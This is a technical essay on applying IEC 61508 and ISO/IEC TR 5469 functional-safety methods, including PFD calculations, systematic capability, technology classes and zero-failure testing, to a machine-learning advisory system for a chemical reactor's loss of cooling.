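(3.8 + 6.84) ÷ (3.8 + 11.4) = 70%

A simple transmitter with a long record in service counts as type A, and a single one can support SIL 2. A newer model with a built-in processor would be type B, and a single one could support only SIL 1, even with the same failure rates and PFD. The plant could then reach SIL 2 by adding a second transmitter or by raising the diagnostic coverage to 90%, which would lift the safe failure fraction to 92.5%. The example uses the simple model, so the trip can keep SIL 2 as long as its controller and valve also qualify.

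More false shutdowns raise a device's safe failure fraction even if its dangerous failures stay the same, which is odd for a measure of safety. If the reactor's transmitter caused nine times as many false shutdowns, with the same dangerous failures as before, its safe failure fraction would rise from 70% to 90% and a single type A transmitter could support SIL 3. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the 2010 edition stressed that only failures that force a safe state count as safe, so a manufacturer can no longer improve the fraction by counting faults that have no effect. But false shutdowns do force a safe state, so they still raise the fraction.

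Route 2H, introduced in the 2010 edition, does not use the safe failure fraction or the two types. It sets a minimum fault tolerance for each level: zero faults for SIL 1, one for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4. For SIL 2, the minimum is zero if demands are rare and one if they are frequent. A single transmitter with a processor could therefore support SIL 2 in the reactor's trip, which Route 1H would not allow at 60% coverage.

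In return, Route 2H requires failure rates from real use of similar devices in similar environments. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) lists IEC 60300-3-2 and ISO 14224 as standards for collecting such data, and says that engineers must improve the design until they are more than 90% confident that it meets the target PFD or PFH. There is no agreed rule for how much experience is enough. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by Exida, a certification company, of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. With 1,000 devices in service, that takes 3.4 years, and the manufacturer has to rely on its customers to record failures properly. A change to the hardware or software can invalidate the data.

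The confidence requirement raises the calculated PFD. Suppose users of the reactor's transmitter recorded 14 undetected dangerous failures in 30 million hours. The best estimate of the failure rate is 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, close to the figure used so far, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. Using the upper limit raises the transmitter's PFD from 2 × 10⁻³ to 2.9 × 10⁻³, and the trip's to 5.9 × 10⁻³. The trip stays in the SIL 2 band but exceeds the reactor's maximum of 5 × 10⁻³, so the plant would have to test it more often or add equipment.

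The third edition will not change this scheme much. IEC's 2025 draft of the hardware part keeps separate limits for type A and type B devices and still defines diagnostic coverage and the safe failure fraction. IEC's list of changes for the final text includes new requirements for diagnostic functions and for analysing common-cause failures, in which one cause disables two or more safeguards together.

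### What the calculation covers in a recommender

For a recommender, these methods apply to the computer that runs the model. The draft of the hardware part has tables of self-tests for processors, memory, data paths, power supplies and clocks; another part of the standard covers software. If the recommender's computer has a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, self-tests that detect 90% of these failures, and a yearly test, its PFD is about 2.2 × 10⁻³.

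With the trip in place, the recommender and the operator together are allowed to fail in one of every five losses of cooling. The computer uses about 1% of that allowance, leaving 99% for wrong advice, the operator's mistakes and the rest of the chain. Without the trip, the whole chain is allowed to fail in only one of every 1,000, and the computer alone would exceed that limit.

Self-tests check whether the computer is working properly, so they cannot detect wrong advice from a model running on a computer that is. If a fault changes one of the model's weights in memory, the computer can detect it because a checksum (a number computed from all the stored weights) no longer matches its reference value. But if the model never learned to recognise a slow loss of cooling, its weights are unchanged and the processor multiplies them correctly, so the self-tests report no fault. Comparing two computers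 that run the same model does not help either, since both produce the same wrong answer. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs might serve as a diagnostic for such errors, but its coverage would be of little use unless engineers knew how often the model is wrong.

Testing the model more often also does not lower its PFD. In the formula, each test resets the probability of a hidden fault to zero, so halving the test interval halves the PFD. But a model that misses one loss of cooling in twenty will miss the same ones after a test as before it, so its PFD stays at 0.05 even with monthly testing. A test that included one of the missed situations could expose the error, but correcting it would mean changing the model, whereas the formula assumes a repair that restores the original.

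Even for the computer's own faults, self-tests help a recommender less than they help a trip. When a self-test finds a fault in the trip, the controller can shut the reactor down, but a recommender can only display that it is out of service. Lundteigen counts a detected failure towards the safe failure fraction only if it forces a safe state or if the plant resolves it quickly compared with the time available to respond to the hazard. One item in her sample checklist for safety reviews is whether, if a fault in a safety-critical input does not trip the process, the designers have treated the fault alarm as safety-critical and defined what the operator must do. A recommender that is the operator's only prompt needs such an alarm, and the alarm has to work even if the recommender's screen fails.

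A blank screen does not put the reactor into a safe state, so it is not a safe failure for this recommender. Because the recommender has almost no safe failures, its safe failure fraction is at best about equal to its diagnostic coverage. As a type B device, a single computer would need at least 60% coverage to support SIL 1 and at least 90% to support SIL 2.

The limits on architecture do not compensate for any of this. Three such computers with 92% coverage, any one of which could prompt the operator, would tolerate two faults, and Route 1H would let them support SIL 4. But if all three ran the same model, they would all miss the same losses of cooling. The standard does not allow a SIL 4 claim on this basis, because the function must also meet requirements for software and for systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, call this the weakest link principle.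 In their example, a function that reaches SIL 2 in every respect except its software, which reaches only SIL 1, is limited to SIL 1.

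## How standards judge software, and what they say about learned software

Software has a systematic capability, a grade that depends on how people specified, wrote and checked it. This grade limits the level of any safety function that uses the software. A recommender's grade would also depend on how it was developed, but the standard's requirements describe a process that starts from a written specification, and a trained model gets most of its behaviour from data.

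### Why software has no failure rate

Suppose the program in the reactor's trip stops the feed once the temperature has stayed above its limit for two seconds. It measures the delay with a 32-bit millisecond counter that returns to zero every 49.7 days. If the counter resets during the two seconds, the program never detects that they have passed, and the trip does not act. The chance that a demand coincides with the reset is about 5 in 10 million, far too small to affect the trip's PFD. But anyone who can calculate this figure already knows about the fault and can correct it. The remaining faults are undiscovered, so nobody knows how many there are or how often the conditions that trigger them occur.

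Unlike records from similar valves, records from similar programs can't make up for missing data, because two programs have the same faults only if they share code or their programmers made the same mistake. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, describes the resulting shift in functional safety. The field dealt mainly with random hardware failures until software took over more of the safety functions, and then turned to systematic failures, which are introduced during design and development.

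A trained model does not quite fit this pattern. Its developers may know that it missed 2% of the loss-of-cooling events in their test data and still be unable to remove the error. Developers of conventional software have no such measured error rate, but its usefulness as a failure rate depends on how well the test data represent the plant.

IEC's 2025 draft of the standard's Part 3, which covers software, describes systematic capability as a measure of confidence that a system avoids and controls systematic faults well enough to meet its safety requirements. The 2010 edition assigns this grade to an element, such as a controller or a program. The grade applies only to a stated function and only if the user follows the element's safety manual. A recommender graded SC 1 for detecting a loss of cooling in one type of reactor would have no grade for the same task in another type, or for advising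 on a restart.

Two independent elements with the same grade can together support the next grade up if a systematic fault in one cannot make the function fail without a second fault in the other. The 2010 edition allows this step only once, so combining many SC 1 elements cannot produce SC 3. A recommender with no grade cannot raise the grade of an element it is paired with.

### Three routes to a grade

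An element can obtain its grade through compliant development (Route 1S in the 2010 edition), proof from use (Route 2S) or an assessment of existing software (Route 3S).

Compliant development means following the standard from the start. Engineers specify what the software must do, design its architecture, divide it into modules, code and test each module, and test the whole against the specification. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to a requirement. Engineers can develop much of a recommender this way, including the code that reads the instruments and the library that multiplies the weights. They must develop the display in a similar way if the function relies on it, because the draft of Part 3 counts human-computer interface functions as safety-related software. The weights differ because a training algorithm adjusts all of them together, and nobody derives any single weight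 from a requirement. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) makes the same division. It assumes that an ordinary functional-safety process can produce the prediction algorithm, but finds no standardised process for controlling risk while a model learns or relearns.

Proof from use replaces evidence about development with evidence from service. The supplier must show, for one specific configuration, that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough. The earlier conditions of use must be close to the new ones, and users must have had an effective way to detect and report failures. The reactor loses cooling once in ten years, so even a hundred identical plants would supply only about ten relevant cases a year. Each retraining also creates a new configuration with no history. Reporting is difficult too, because if an experienced operator opens the valve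 without waiting for advice, nobody may notice that the advice never came.

The third edition of the standard develops this route more than it addresses trained models. According to IEC's list of changes to Part 3, that part now incorporates a 2016 specification on existing software and extends the requirements to SC 3 and SC 4. IEC also says that Part 7, an overview of techniques, has a revised annex on proof from use, with new explanations and examples.

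An assessment of existing software suits a program written without the standard in mind, such as a commercial operating system. The assessor looks for equivalent evidence: a specification as precise as the standard would have required, records of reviews and tests, and an analysis of how the software can fail. The assessor also needs evidence that the functions the plant does not use cannot interfere with the ones it uses. A recommender built on another company's general-purpose model would probably fail on the specification. It would also be hard to show that the unused functions cannot interfere, since they make up nearly everything the model can do.

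### Technique tables and the properties behind them

To comply, developers use the tables in Part 3, which list techniques for each stage of the work and rate each technique at every SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation for or against. Fault detection, for example, has no recommendation at SIL 1, is recommended at SIL 2 and is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, should explain the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

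The techniques are meant to give the software certain properties, which the standard lists in a separate annex. Sovrano and Masetti report that the properties for software architecture include correctness with respect to the safety requirements, freedom from intrinsic design faults, simplicity and understandability, predictable behaviour, and a design that people can verify and test. The annex also ranks how rigorously each technique can establish a property. The lowest rank has few or no objective acceptance criteria, and the highest requires systematic reasoning that the property holds.

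This matters for learned software because the standard allows techniques outside its tables if they meet the same objectives. A developer could in principle argue directly that a trained model has the properties, without using the tables, but each property is hard to show.

### The properties that a trained model strains

The trip has a one-sentence requirement: stop the feed when the temperature has exceeded the limit for two seconds. The recommender has to advise opening the valve when the cooling fails, but this leaves open what counts as a failure if the flow declines slowly or two instruments disagree. In a learned system, the training data determine what counts. Reviewers can check the model against the data, but they have no complete specification for checking the data. ISO/IEC describe learned functions as less specification-driven than others, and warn that a model is incorrect if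 its data do not cover important cases. Adding data can make this worse, because more examples of common situations can make a model handle rare ones less well. Thirty years of plant records would contain about three losses of cooling. The other examples would have to come from a simulator, and its behaviour, including any errors, would then become the real specification.

Engineers can write a partial specification, such as a rule that advice must appear whenever coolant flow stays below a fifth of its normal value for ten seconds. Testers can thoroughly check whether the recommender follows this rule. But a conventional alarm could apply the rule just as well, and the plant presumably bought the recommender for cases that no such rule covers.

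A design fault in a conventional program lies in particular lines of code. To correct the clock fault in the trip's program, an engineer changes a few lines and can show that the rest is unchanged. A model that misses slow losses of cooling has no single faulty weight to replace. Retraining it on more examples of slow losses changes many weights, and the new model may miss fast losses that the old one recognised. TR 5469 lists this non-separability of behaviour among the problems of verification. Engineers must therefore repeat the earlier tests after every correction, so the third edition's requirements on regression testing will be especially demanding for a trained model.

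*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* takes the stricter view that existing standards allow neither safety requirements with probabilistic behaviour nor a design with an explicit probability of failing to meet its requirements. On this view, a model known to miss 2% of losses of cooling has a design fault, and lowering the percentage would not remove it. The argument is convincing for software considered alone, but weaker for the safety function as a whole, because the standard has always allowed a function to have a stated probability of failing because of its hardware.

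Understandability matters to assessors and operators for different reasons. An assessor can read the trip's program in an afternoon but learns almost nothing from reading a network's weights. Sovrano and Masetti connect understandability with a principle they call observability-in-depth, which aims to prevent a false sense of safety caused by lack of information. A recommender can display a reason beside its advice, such as a 40% fall in coolant flow, which may help the operator judge the advice. The displayed reason helps the assessor only if it actually produced the advice. Some systems generate an explanation separately, and it can look sensible even when the advice rests on something else.

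Predictable software gives the same output whenever its inputs repeat, and engineers know in advance how it will respond to readings that nobody has tried. The first requirement is easier for a model with fixed weights to meet, although a language model that chooses its words partly at random fails it unless its developers turn the randomness off. The second is harder. Engineers can look up the temperature at which the trip changes its response, but nobody chose the boundaries at which a network's advice changes, and two nearly identical sets of readings may lie on opposite sides of one.

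A system that keeps learning during operation is not even repeatable. According to TR 5469, continuous improvement undermines verification and validation because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. A plant can avoid this by freezing the weights and treating each retrained version as modified software that must be verified and validated again.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) concludes from these difficulties that choosing safety measures by SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes an assurance case instead, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. A similar idea appears in IEC's 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1, the general requirements, which mentions a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity. But that safety case must show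 that the system meets all the relevant requirements, whereas the paper's proposal would replace some of them. The proposal would also leave more to the assessor's judgment, because two assessors who compare a project with the same table will usually agree on what is missing but may well disagree about whether an argument is good enough.

### What the 2010 edition says about artificial intelligence

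The 2010 edition mentions AI in row 5 of its software architecture table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Sovrano and Masetti present this as a rule against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards, as does *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. *AI at work* (2021) keeps to the table's narrower wording and applies the entry to AI functions for error correction.

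The narrower reading of the text is right, because the entry concerns AI that corrects faults, and a recommender that advises opening an emergency valve does not correct faults. The entry would clearly cover a model that detects a frozen temperature transmitter and supplies the trip with its own estimate of the temperature. *AI at work* also points out that Part 7 calls AI a very efficient way to predict, correct and control faults. That description assumes rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it, which fits the expert systems of earlier decades better than a trained network. But the description also covers maintenance and supervision, which gives the broad reading a little support.

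*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* explains the table's entry for AI by pointing to dynamic reconfiguration, and treats repeated learning as an example. The table rates dynamic reconfiguration in a separate row, with the same marks as AI. In that row, the term means moving software onto the remaining hardware after a part has failed, so the row does not obviously apply to learning, and even less to a model with frozen weights.

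A supplier gains little from the narrow reading. Sovrano and Masetti attribute the entry to the risk that AI makes correctness, freedom from design faults, understandability and predictability harder to achieve. These concerns apply to a trained model whether it corrects faults or gives advice, and a recommender that falls outside row 5 must still meet every other requirement in Part 3. The broad reading can wrongly suggest that SIL 1 is open to any AI, when the blank at SIL 1 means only that row 5 contains no recommendation against AI at that level.

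Choosing another standard does not easily avoid these restrictions. Sovrano and Masetti describe the standards for process plants, machinery and railways as equally rigid about AI, and name ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, as the only one they know of that allows it. Their reason is that ISO 26262 does not mention AI, which is weak evidence of acceptance. TR 5469 more cautiously reports that, as of 2024, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and some explicitly prohibited it.

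### Usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 is an attempt to fill this gap. As a technical report, it contains information but no requirements, so nobody can claim conformity with it. It gives an example classification scheme with two scales. The usage level describes how the AI affects the safety function, and the technology class describes how far known methods can show that the AI is safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of the report, contains the full scheme. The table applies the six usage levels to the reactor.

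| Usage level | Where the AI is | Possible example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A model that opens the emergency valve itself |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, with no automated decisions | A recommender that is the operator's only prompt |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that drafts the trip's program |
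| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design the alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The production optimiser |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of segregation | A sales forecast on a separate network |

A recommender for emergencies belongs in level A2 or C. TR 5469's example of A2 is a diagnostic function, so placing a recommender there is an interpretation. The definition fits, though, because the model is part of the safety-related system and a person makes the decision. Level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk".

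This condition rules out level C for the reactor's recommender, even with the trip in place. The plant still needs the advice to bring explosions down to the tolerable 10⁻⁴ a year, so the recommender is at A2. A better trip, with a PFD of 10⁻³, would bring explosions down to 10⁻⁴ a year without any advice, and the same recommender could then move to C. The level depends on the rest of the plant, so a supplier cannot set it in advance.

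The production optimiser fits level C more clearly, because TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. For level D, the optimiser would have to be segregated so that it could not have any such effect, for instance by an independent device that enforces a minimum coolant flow.

An alarm filter is harder to classify. If it automatically hides an alarm that the risk analysis credits, it makes a decision inside the safety function with no person involved. That arguably puts it at A1, above a recommender that proposes emergency actions, even though the filter never moves a valve and many people would think of it as less intrusive.

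The distinction between A1 and A2 also does not reflect large differences in how well operators can check the advice. An operator with ten minutes and a separate flow meter to check it is at A2, but so is one with thirty seconds and no other information, even though the second operator's decision is nearly automatic.

TR 5469 describes three steps of risk reduction (safe design, protective devices and information for end users) and deals only with AI in protective devices. A recommender that has to prevent four out of five explosions belongs with the protective devices, although a supplier might use this division to argue that advice is only information and therefore outside the subject. The recommender has a numerical share in the risk reduction, which instructions and warnings for users do not normally have.

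### Technology classes I to III

An AI technology's class depends on what developers can demonstrate. It is in class I if they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in class III if neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough.

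A single system can contain elements of different classes. TR 5469 says the libraries that run a neural network are likely to be class I, and the deep learning model is likely to be class II or III. It says models whose parameters engineers set by hand, such as simple linear functions and logical rules, can also be class I. For the reactor, an equation balancing the heat from the reaction against the heat the coolant removes could qualify if engineers chose its few coefficients from known chemistry.

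A small network that reads eight instruments might reach class II. A computer can test ten values of each instrument in every combination, which makes 100 million cases. But a slow loss of cooling is a sequence of readings, and there are far too many possible sequences to test, so the developers would need a further argument to cover the cases between those they tested. A large language model that also reads maintenance notes and answers operators' questions would probably be class III, because nobody can list the inputs it might receive.

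A model's class depends on its application and usage level as well as its type. TR 5469 notes that the effectiveness of the additional methods varies with both, so one network might be class II in one plant and class III in another. The boundary also moves as methods improve, and TR 5469 describes the lack of methods for class III as the position when it was published in January 2024. One weakness of the scheme is that it is partly circular, because a developer shows that a model is class II by finding methods that make it safe enough, which is most of the work that the classification was supposed to guide.

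The requirements depend on both the class and the usage level. For class I, existing standards apply at every usage level. For class II, levels A1 to C need an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer works out from existing risk-reduction concepts and TR 5469's review of methods. For class III at these levels, TR 5469 states that no known set of properties and methods reduces the risk enough. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts suffice for all three classes. Only level D allows learning during operation; at the other levels, training must be done offline during development.

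TR 5469 offers no recognised way to justify the reactor's level C production optimiser if it is class III, even though the optimiser is outside the safety function. Under IEC 61508, the plant would not have to designate the same optimiser as safety-related, whatever its technology, if it met the conditions for ordinary control systems. In practice, the two documents probably differ less, because those conditions include evidence for the claimed failure rate, which a class III model would rarely have.

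TR 5469 divides the development of AI that existing standards do not cover into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, the developer names the desirable properties, finds methods that address them and sets criteria for acceptance. For the recommender, a criterion for the data might be a minimum number of slow losses of cooling, with different starting temperatures. A criterion for training might be a maximum share of losses missed in cases held back from training, and one for processing might be a time limit for producing the advice. The developer has to choose and defend these numbers, because TR 5469 provides only the procedure. The criteria then have to fit into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which TR 5469 suggests presenting as an assurance case.

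### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 brings the technology classes into the standard. The 2025 draft of Part 4 defines "software technology classes", with artificial intelligence in brackets after the term, and the draft of Part 1 uses them to set the scope. The standard applies to class I software, and to class II in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The scope mentions class III only in a note explaining that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore describe a computer as suitable for SIL 2 even if the model running on it had no recognised route to any SIL.

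The drafts of Parts 1 and 3 are inconsistent. In the scope that IEC published for comment, Part 3 applies to classes I, II and III without conditions, and only a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. But Part 3 covers software within the scope of Part 1, so the narrower scope in Part 1 should prevail. The two parts also cite different clause numbers for the definitions. The scope in the Part 1 draft refers to the "additional requirements" of TS 22440, but the draft does not list TS 22440 among its normative references, the documents that users must apply along with the standard. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask how binding those requirements are.

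The draft has an annex to Part 3 on "data driven systems", but its headings concern systems with few or many configurable parameters, such as a controller in which the plant sets the trip limit, not models that learn from examples. Two other changes affect a recommender more. The final text of Part 3 moves the analysis of software failures to the architectural design phase, when designers can still easily add a separate alarm. It also adds requirements for offline support tools, which plausibly include the software that trains a model, since that software produces the weights.

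The wording on classes comes from drafts that IEC circulated in February 2025, and the final text may differ. According to IEC's summary of the final Part 1, the scope still deals with AI through software technology classes, and the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to external guidance. The summary does not give the conditions for each class, so the treatment of class II and the absence of class III from the scope remain provisional. The draft of Part 3 listed AI among the changes, but IEC's summary of the final version does not, though this may only be an editing choice.

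Part 3 reached the final stage of approval on 1 June 2026, according to IEC, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed in November. The third edition was still unpublished in early December. Until it is published, plants have only the single row on AI in the 2010 edition, and no technology classes.

TS 22440 is further behind. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 both list the project, which should help keep the two documents consistent. If the third edition keeps the draft's wording and appears before TS 22440 is complete, a class II recommender will fall within the standard while some of the material it depends on is still missing. The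 recommender's developer could follow TR 5469 in the meantime, but would have to persuade an assessor without a shared set of requirements.

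## Whether a learned system's errors can be counted as a failure rate

It is disputed whether a learned system's error rate belongs in the PFD calculation. If a recommender misses 2 of every 100 losses of cooling in a careful test, its developers might want to add 0.02 to the 0.0022 for its computer. IEC 61508 normally excludes software errors from that sum because they are systematic.

### The case for counting errors

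Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a learned system's errors can be counted as a failure rate. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They start from the hazard analysis, which treats any control system as a black box. The safety integrity level a system needs depends on the consequences of its failure, so a learned system needs the same level as a conventional one in its place. They also say that many machine-learning models are statistical models fitted to data, and that such a model has some probability of error even if its developers made no mistake. They conclude that engineers should estimate that probability and count it toward the limit on dangerous random failures.

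For SIL 1, where the probability of failure on demand (PFD) must stay below 0.1, one suggested split is 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. That leaves nothing for the display, the operator or the valve, so the algorithm in a recommender would need a smaller share. The limit is looser for the reactor with its trip, because the whole chain from sensor to valve is allowed to fail in one of every five losses of cooling.

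Braband and Schäbe attribute the errors to random behaviour of the software itself. This is wrong for a model with fixed weights, which repeats its errors whenever the inputs repeat. Butler and Finelli offer a better foundation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, although they doubt that such reliability can be quantified. They accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but argue that its errors appear at random times because its surroundings supply inputs in a random sequence. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, likewise distinguish deterministic from predictable behaviour. The reactor's model may always miss a slow loss of cooling, but nobody knows whether the next loss will be slow.

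There is a precedent for such figures in British nuclear plants, where, according to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, statistical methods have succeeded in assessing protection software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where engineers can quantify software reliability, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, but he doubts that quantifying it is practical in every case. Few measurements support the usual alternative, which is to follow a standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on what reliability they can claim for software built with the practices for a given SIL.

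Braband and Schäbe illustrate the estimate with a classifier that uses a single number. In the reactor's terms, suppose the recommender computes a score from the instruments and advises opening the valve when the score exceeds a threshold z. If the scores in losses of cooling follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of missing a loss is:

α = Φ((z − m) ÷ σ)

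Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold 1.96 standard deviations below the mean gives α = 0.025. But the developers know m and σ only from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe replace each with the least favourable value that the sample allows. For each replacement they add γ, the probability that the true value is even worse, which gives a total of α + 2γ. This is 0.05 when α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

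A smaller sample requires a lower threshold. With 1,000 recorded or simulated losses, the threshold has to lie about 2.1 sample standard deviations below the sample mean to support the claim of 0.05. With 30 losses, it has to lie 3.2 below. The lower threshold would produce more unnecessary advice to open the valve during normal running.

This calculation works because the example assumes a normal distribution, and Braband and Schäbe call it academic for that reason. Nobody knows the equivalent distribution for a network that reads eight instruments over time. Braband and Schäbe end with an unsolved challenge in which points on a plane belong to two classes and the rule that separates them is unknown. The task is to find assumptions that would support a safety argument and that someone could check in practice. They conclude that if nobody can do this, at least some kinds of algorithm are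 unusable for safety. They show where an error probability would go in the calculation, but they do not supply one for a realistic model.

### The zero-failure test

Without a formula for the error probability, developers can test the model as a black box. Suppose it fails with the same probability p on every demand, and that one demand does not affect another. Its chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a PFD below p with 95% confidence, the engineers choose n large enough that a model exactly as bad as p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

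(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 the result is 28.4, so the test needs 29 failure-free demands. For p = 0.01 it is 298.1, so the test needs 299. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Claim | Failure-free demands needed | Time at 0.1 demands a year | Where the figure arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.2 | 14 | 140 years | Limit for the whole advisory chain with the trip |
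| PFD below 0.1 | 29 | 290 years | Easier end of SIL 1 |
| PFD below 0.05 | 59 | 590 years | Braband and Schäbe's share for the algorithm |
| PFD below 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 years | Easier end of SIL 2 |
| PFD below 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 years | Limit for the whole chain without the trip |

IEC 61508 has its own table of this kind, in an informative annex to Part 7. Daniels and Tudor reprint it in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). At 95% confidence, the table gives 300 demands for SIL 1, about ten times the 29 above, because it uses the stricter end of each band. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, does not consider the annex a helpful guide.

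A pass is weaker evidence than "95% confidence" may suggest. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some time without failing should give it only a one in two chance of running for as long again without failing. The same holds approximately for demands, so a model that has passed 29 demands has about an even chance of passing the next 29.

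The test also rejects many models that meet the claim. A model with a true PFD of 0.05 is well within the claimed limit of 0.1, yet it has only a 23% chance of passing all 29 demands. Even a model with a PFD of 0.01 fails the test about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow one failure, although Daniels and Tudor say that any failure means starting again. To support a claim that the PFD is below 0.1, 46 demands with no more than one failure are enough, provided that the engineers choose this rule beforehand and do not change the model.

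Even a hundred identical reactors would take about three years to produce the 29 demands and about thirty years to produce the 299, so in practice the tests have to use simulated demands.

Butler and Finelli showed that such testing is impractical for flight controls. Verifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours would take more than a million years of tests for a system that handles ten inputs a second. But they make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the same target takes 16 days. The reactor's recommender receives inputs even less often. If each simulated loss takes ten minutes to run, a computer finishes 299 in about two days and 2,995 in about three weeks.

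In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied that their 1993 result set a fixed numerical limit on what statistics can establish, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list post *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, nevertheless takes the result to mean that statistics cannot establish in advance that a function meets a requirement of SIL 2 or above. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the method of judging answers. The reactor example supports this point, since computing time would not prevent even a claim of 0.001.

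Counting demands covers only errors of omission, because errors of commission can occur without a demand. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) makes the same distinction for an emergency shutdown device, where a command without a cause is an event in continuous time. For errors of commission, the test needs ln 20 ÷ λ failure-free hours to show a rate below λ. Showing by this test that the reactor's production optimiser has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years at one plant.

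All these figures depend on five premises:

- The test contains each kind of demand in the proportion in which the plant will meet it.
- The outcome of one demand does not affect the outcome of another.
- The testers recognise every wrong answer.
- The model in service is exactly the model that passed.
- The plant continues to produce the same mix of demands.

### Memory, repeated scenarios and wrong answers

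Daniels and Tudor, writing in the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, consider the Bernoulli process a fundamentally flawed model of software failure. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with two outcomes and a fixed probability of success. One of their examples is a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output. The program works 65,535 times in a row, which would give great confidence in it, but it is certain to fail on the next run.

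Ladkin replied in the same journal that this is a misuse of the method. An evaluator must first define a trial with a known starting state, then show that earlier trials cannot influence it. If the operators reset all memory before each trial, the counter always starts at zero and the objection no longer applies. Without that reset, the trials are not independent and nobody should apply the formula to them.

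Daniels and Tudor concede that the formula may suit a software interlock without memory. A frozen network that reads the last ten minutes of plant data and keeps nothing else is closer to such an interlock than most conventional programs are, so in this respect a learned model can be easier to evaluate than ordinary software. A recommender that keeps a running summary of the shift, or a record of its conversation with the operator, lacks this advantage because its testers would have to include a realistic history in each trial.

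Simulated demands can depend on each other in a different way. Suppose engineers write ten scenarios and produce 300 test cases by adding slight noise to the readings. If the model's success depends only on the scenario, the test contains ten independent demands, not 300. Ten demands without a failure show only that the PFD is below 0.26 at 95% confidence, which is not enough to show that it meets the reactor's limit of 0.2.

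Errors are easier to recognise in a simulator than in a plant, because whoever runs the simulation knows when the cooling failed. The testers still have to define a correct answer, including how soon the advice must appear and whether it may be qualified. Random oversights by the checking program change the result only slightly. If it misses one wrong answer in ten, a test that appears to show a PFD below 0.01 actually shows one below about 0.011. A consistent mistake is far worse, because further tests would not reveal it. For example, a program that accepts any message naming the emergency valve would also accept advice to keep the valve closed.

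### Retraining and unnoticed inputs

A test result applies to one version of the software. Daniels and Tudor require a new test after any change unless the developers can justify keeping the old results. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a correction shouldn't be trusted automatically, because a bad one can make a program worse by any amount, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Retraining carries the same risk and requires the same evidence.

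Reliability growth models extrapolate from a program's improvement so far, which might let a developer avoid a full test after each correction. But further testing brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear early and leave the rare ones. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers had tested the program for 22 times its mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Most reliability growth models also assume that every correction works.

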